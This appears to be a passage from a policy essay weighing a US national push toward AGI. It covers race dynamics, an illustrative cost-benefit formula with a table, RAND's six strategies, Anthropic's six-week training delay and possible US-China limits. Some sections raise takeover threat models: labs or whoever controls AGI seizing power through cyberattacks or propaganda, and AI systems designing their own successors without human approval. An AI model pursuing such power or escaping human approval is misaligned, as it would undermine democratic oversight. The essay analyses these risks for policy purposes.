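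Real governments choose more than once and can watch each other, so they have ways out of the trap that they would lack if they chose only once. They also have different priorities. If China cares more about robots and factories than about AGI, as Chan believes, it might ignore a modest American program, but a public campaign for a century of dominance would be harder to ignore.

### Accidents and concentrated power

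Miles Brundage expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. He thinks rival companies are already cutting corners, and that this will do more harm as models grow more capable. A company that skips a test today may release a chatbot that gives bad advice, but with a more capable model it might release one that helps someone make a biological weapon.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competing teams choose their safety precautions. In the model, more teams and greater enmity between them could raise the chance of a disaster. More surprisingly, better information about each team's capability could also raise it, because a team that knew it was slightly behind had a reason to take more risk. This result counts against Sarah Kreps's hope that a fast, open race would be safer, since a laboratory might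 also learn from that openness exactly how much safety work it has to skip to compete.

Aschenbrenner has a good reply to the safety objection. He argues that a large lead would make AGI safer because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could stop for several months to fix a problem. A push that produced such a lead might therefore reduce the risk of an accident. But the lead would have to be much larger than the few months that now separate the best American and Chinese models, and officials would have to stop while ahead, after telling Congress and the public that speed was essential.

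A race to AGI could also lead to war, because a rival that expects to lose may attack before the race ends. For this reason, Frelinger and Mueller treat the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as a security risk to the United States.

The danger of concentrated power would remain even if the system worked perfectly and nobody went to war. Whoever controlled the first AGI might be able to monitor opponents, tailor propaganda to each voter and replace officials who refused improper orders. Segal warns that private laboratories with superintelligence could seize power through cyberattacks, political influence or exotic weapons. Because of this danger, Beall would keep nationalization as an option in case AGI threatens the constitutional order.

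Nationalization would move that power from a company to the president. SCSP's memo gives Congress and the courts no role in overseeing its AGI programs. SCSP's Vision, however, calls the separation of powers an enduring American strength because it keeps any one person or faction from using power arbitrarily. A push could follow that principle if, for example, Congress had to approve certain uses of the system and an inspector general could read its logs. These checks would take time, but much less than building the data center.

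### When a push would pay

A simple formula brings the four premises together. The numbers that follow are illustrative and do not estimate the real risks. A push is worthwhile if

q × (Δp × V − Δr × L) > C

Here *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in the period, and Δp is the amount by which the push raises the chance that the United States is first. *V* is the value of being first instead of second. Δr is the added chance of a catastrophe if AGI arrives, *L* is the loss from that catastrophe, and *C* is the cost of the program.

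If Δp is 0.1, *V* is 100, *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 1, a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good, and the push raises the American chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The table shows how much added risk would be tolerable.

| Chance that AGI comes in the period (*q*) | The push pays if the added risk of catastrophe (Δr) is |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.9 percent |
| 0.3 | below about 0.67 percent |
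| 0.1 | never, because even a perfectly safe push would only break even |

Near AGI is therefore not enough to justify a push. Even if AGI were certain to arrive, a push that added a 1 percent risk of catastrophe would do more harm than good. A forecast that AGI is unlikely before 2030 would rule out the program without any debate about safety.

The value of winning can matter more than when AGI arrives. If *V* is only 50, because China would catch up quickly, the tolerable risk at *q* = 1 drops from 0.9 to 0.4 percent. Reducing *q* from 1 to 0.3 while leaving *V* unchanged lowers it only to 0.67 percent. Strategists might therefore learn more by studying how long a lead would last than by arguing about whether AGI will come in 2028 or 2035.

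Aschenbrenner's reply, that an American lead would make catastrophe less likely, corresponds to a negative Δr. If the lead reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the push would be worthwhile even at *q* = 0.1, since 0.1 × (10 + 1) is 1.1, slightly more than the cost. Because *L* is so large, the decision can depend on whether a push makes AGI slightly safer or slightly more dangerous, and nobody can currently measure such small changes in risk.

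The formula also overstates the value of a push in one respect, because it counts catastrophes only if AGI arrives. A rival might start a war over an AGI project that would never have succeeded. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and Δr is 0.3 percent. The push then has a net value of 0.3 × (10 − 3) − 1, or 1.1. If a war would also cause a loss of 1,000, raising the chance of war by 0.11 percentage points would cancel that gain.

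It is too harsh in another respect, because some of the spending would be useful even without AGI. A new power plant can supply homes and factories, and better security protects today's models. If such benefits repaid half the program's cost, *C* would fall to 0.5. A push would then be worthwhile at *q* = 0.1 if the added risk stayed below 0.5 percent.

The president may also be able to wait. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and Δr is 0.5 percent. Starting now is then worth 0.3 × (10 − 5) − 1, or 0.5. If a reliable warning will come in a year, and starting then would still add 8 percentage points to the chance of winning, the government could wait and pay for the program only if it were needed. Waiting would then be worth 0.3 × (8 − 5 − 1), or 0.6. If the delay reduced the benefit to 7 points, waiting would be worth only 0.3, and starting now would be better.

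Waiting therefore makes sense only if the warning is reliable and the country can start quickly when it comes. METR's evaluators found it hard to judge how much AI was speeding up research even inside an American laboratory, so a clear warning is far from certain. To reduce what it loses by waiting, the government could choose sites, connect them to the grid and draft contracts with companies before deciding whether to build anything.

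### RAND's six strategies

A government has options besides a decisive push and doing nothing. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) argue that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan listed useful short- and medium-term steps but the country still lacked a comprehensive strategy. They compare six archetypal strategies, each with a different main goal. The names in the table come from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, an AI-written summary of their paper. The last column covers how each strategy would bear on a push.

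| Strategy | Main goal | Relation to a push for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Technology leadership | Stay ahead in the best models and chips | The closest to a push |
| Domestic diffusion | Get businesses and agencies to use AI | Pays off even if AGI comes late |
| Global networks | Make other countries rely on American chips and cloud services | Adds customers, who may resent depending on one supplier |
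| Domestic safety | Prevent catastrophic accidents and misuse | Would set conditions on a push and might slow it |
| Benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and education | Could keep voters willing to pay for a long effort |
| Benefits for the world | Help other countries with development, health and climate | Gives them less reason to oppose an American lead |

Of the six strategies, only technology leadership depends heavily on winning a race, and even it could aim at better chips and safer models without treating AGI as the point at which the race is won. The other five would still have value if AGI came in 2045 or if China reached it first. The six would compete for some of the same money and officials, so a president who claimed to follow all of them would still have to say which had priority.

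Mazarr and Agachi end with several "no-regret" steps, which are worth taking however AI develops. In a separate argument that RAND summarized in February 2026, Mazarr listed five steps toward a more competitive society that come close to that standard. He wants the government to build its own AI expertise and spread AI skills through the population. He would also use AI and narrowly drawn laws to improve the information people receive, combine AI with reforms that cut bureaucracy, and support uses of AI that widen opportunity.

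A tax agency that learned to use AI well could answer taxpayers faster today, and its staff would better understand an AGI if one arrived. But every measure carries some risk of regret. An agency can waste years on software that does not work, and money spent on training workers can't be spent on missiles. A stricter test is whether each step would be worth its cost even if *q* were zero. Securing hospital networks would easily pass this test, while a cluster that only a government AGI program could use would fail it.

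Jackson adds that the value of AI to a country depends on its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. A country with slightly weaker models could therefore benefit more overall if it avoided a major blackout. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* recommends practical steps now because nobody can know how AI will develop, which is a clearer argument for preparing than for racing.

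### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, is one of the likely winners of a race, proposed deliberately slowing down instead of pushing ahead in his 2026 essays on pacing the frontier. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on November 30, he announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to speed up its research on AI capabilities.

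In December, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, gave a median estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, only about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A small effect is unsurprising when one company delays one stage of its work while its own research and its competitors' work continue.

The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic used the six weeks to prevent a theft or fix a serious flaw in its next model. It is also a small, practical test of the promise in Amodei's 2024 entente strategy and Aschenbrenner's essays that a developer with a lead will use some of it to work on safety.

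A government could make pacing more effective by applying it to every American laboratory at once, so that no company would lose business to a domestic rival for being careful. The lead over China would limit how long such a pause could last. If the best Chinese models are six months behind and keep improving at their usual rate, a six-month American pause would use up the whole lead. A national push could therefore allow a longer pause by widening the lead, provided that China did not speed up in response.

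### Negotiated limits with China

A longer pause would need China's agreement. In the example with expected harm of 20, a country gains 8 by breaking an agreement and accelerating alone, so the agreement could hold if the expected penalty for cheating were more than 8. With a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the penalty itself would have to exceed 16, and with a 10 percent chance it would have to exceed 80, equal to the whole first-mover advantage. Better inspection is therefore more useful than harsher threats, though it is hard to design for AI.

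Officials would also have to agree on what to limit. Computing power is the easiest thing to count, but the United States has far more of it than China. By Segal's figures for 2025, an equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up four-fifths of its cluster performance, while a freeze would preserve an American advantage of five to one. The naval powers faced this problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain five tons of battleships each for every three of Japan's. The treaty stopped an expensive race for more than a decade, but many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

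The two governments might find it easier to accept a limit on particular activities. They could agree, for example, that no laboratory would let AI systems design their own successors without human approval at each stage. Neither country would have to shrink its industry, but inspectors would find compliance much harder to check than the number of chips.

The United States and China have agreed on little about AI so far. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Prospects for talks on AI improved after May 2026, according to CNAS, and the two governments planned to discuss AI governance when Xi visited Washington that September. Before the talks, Stokes thought the best realistic outcome was that both sides would find them constructive. He and Remler had proposed starting with measures to prevent accidents involving military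 AI, which would not restrict what either side could develop.

In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year. Limits on the race to AGI itself remained a proposal. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that people who disagree about AGI could still work toward a security architecture that keeps rivals stable enough to cooperate. A hotline for AI accidents would be a small part of that architecture, and could help a president avoid blaming the wrong country in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.
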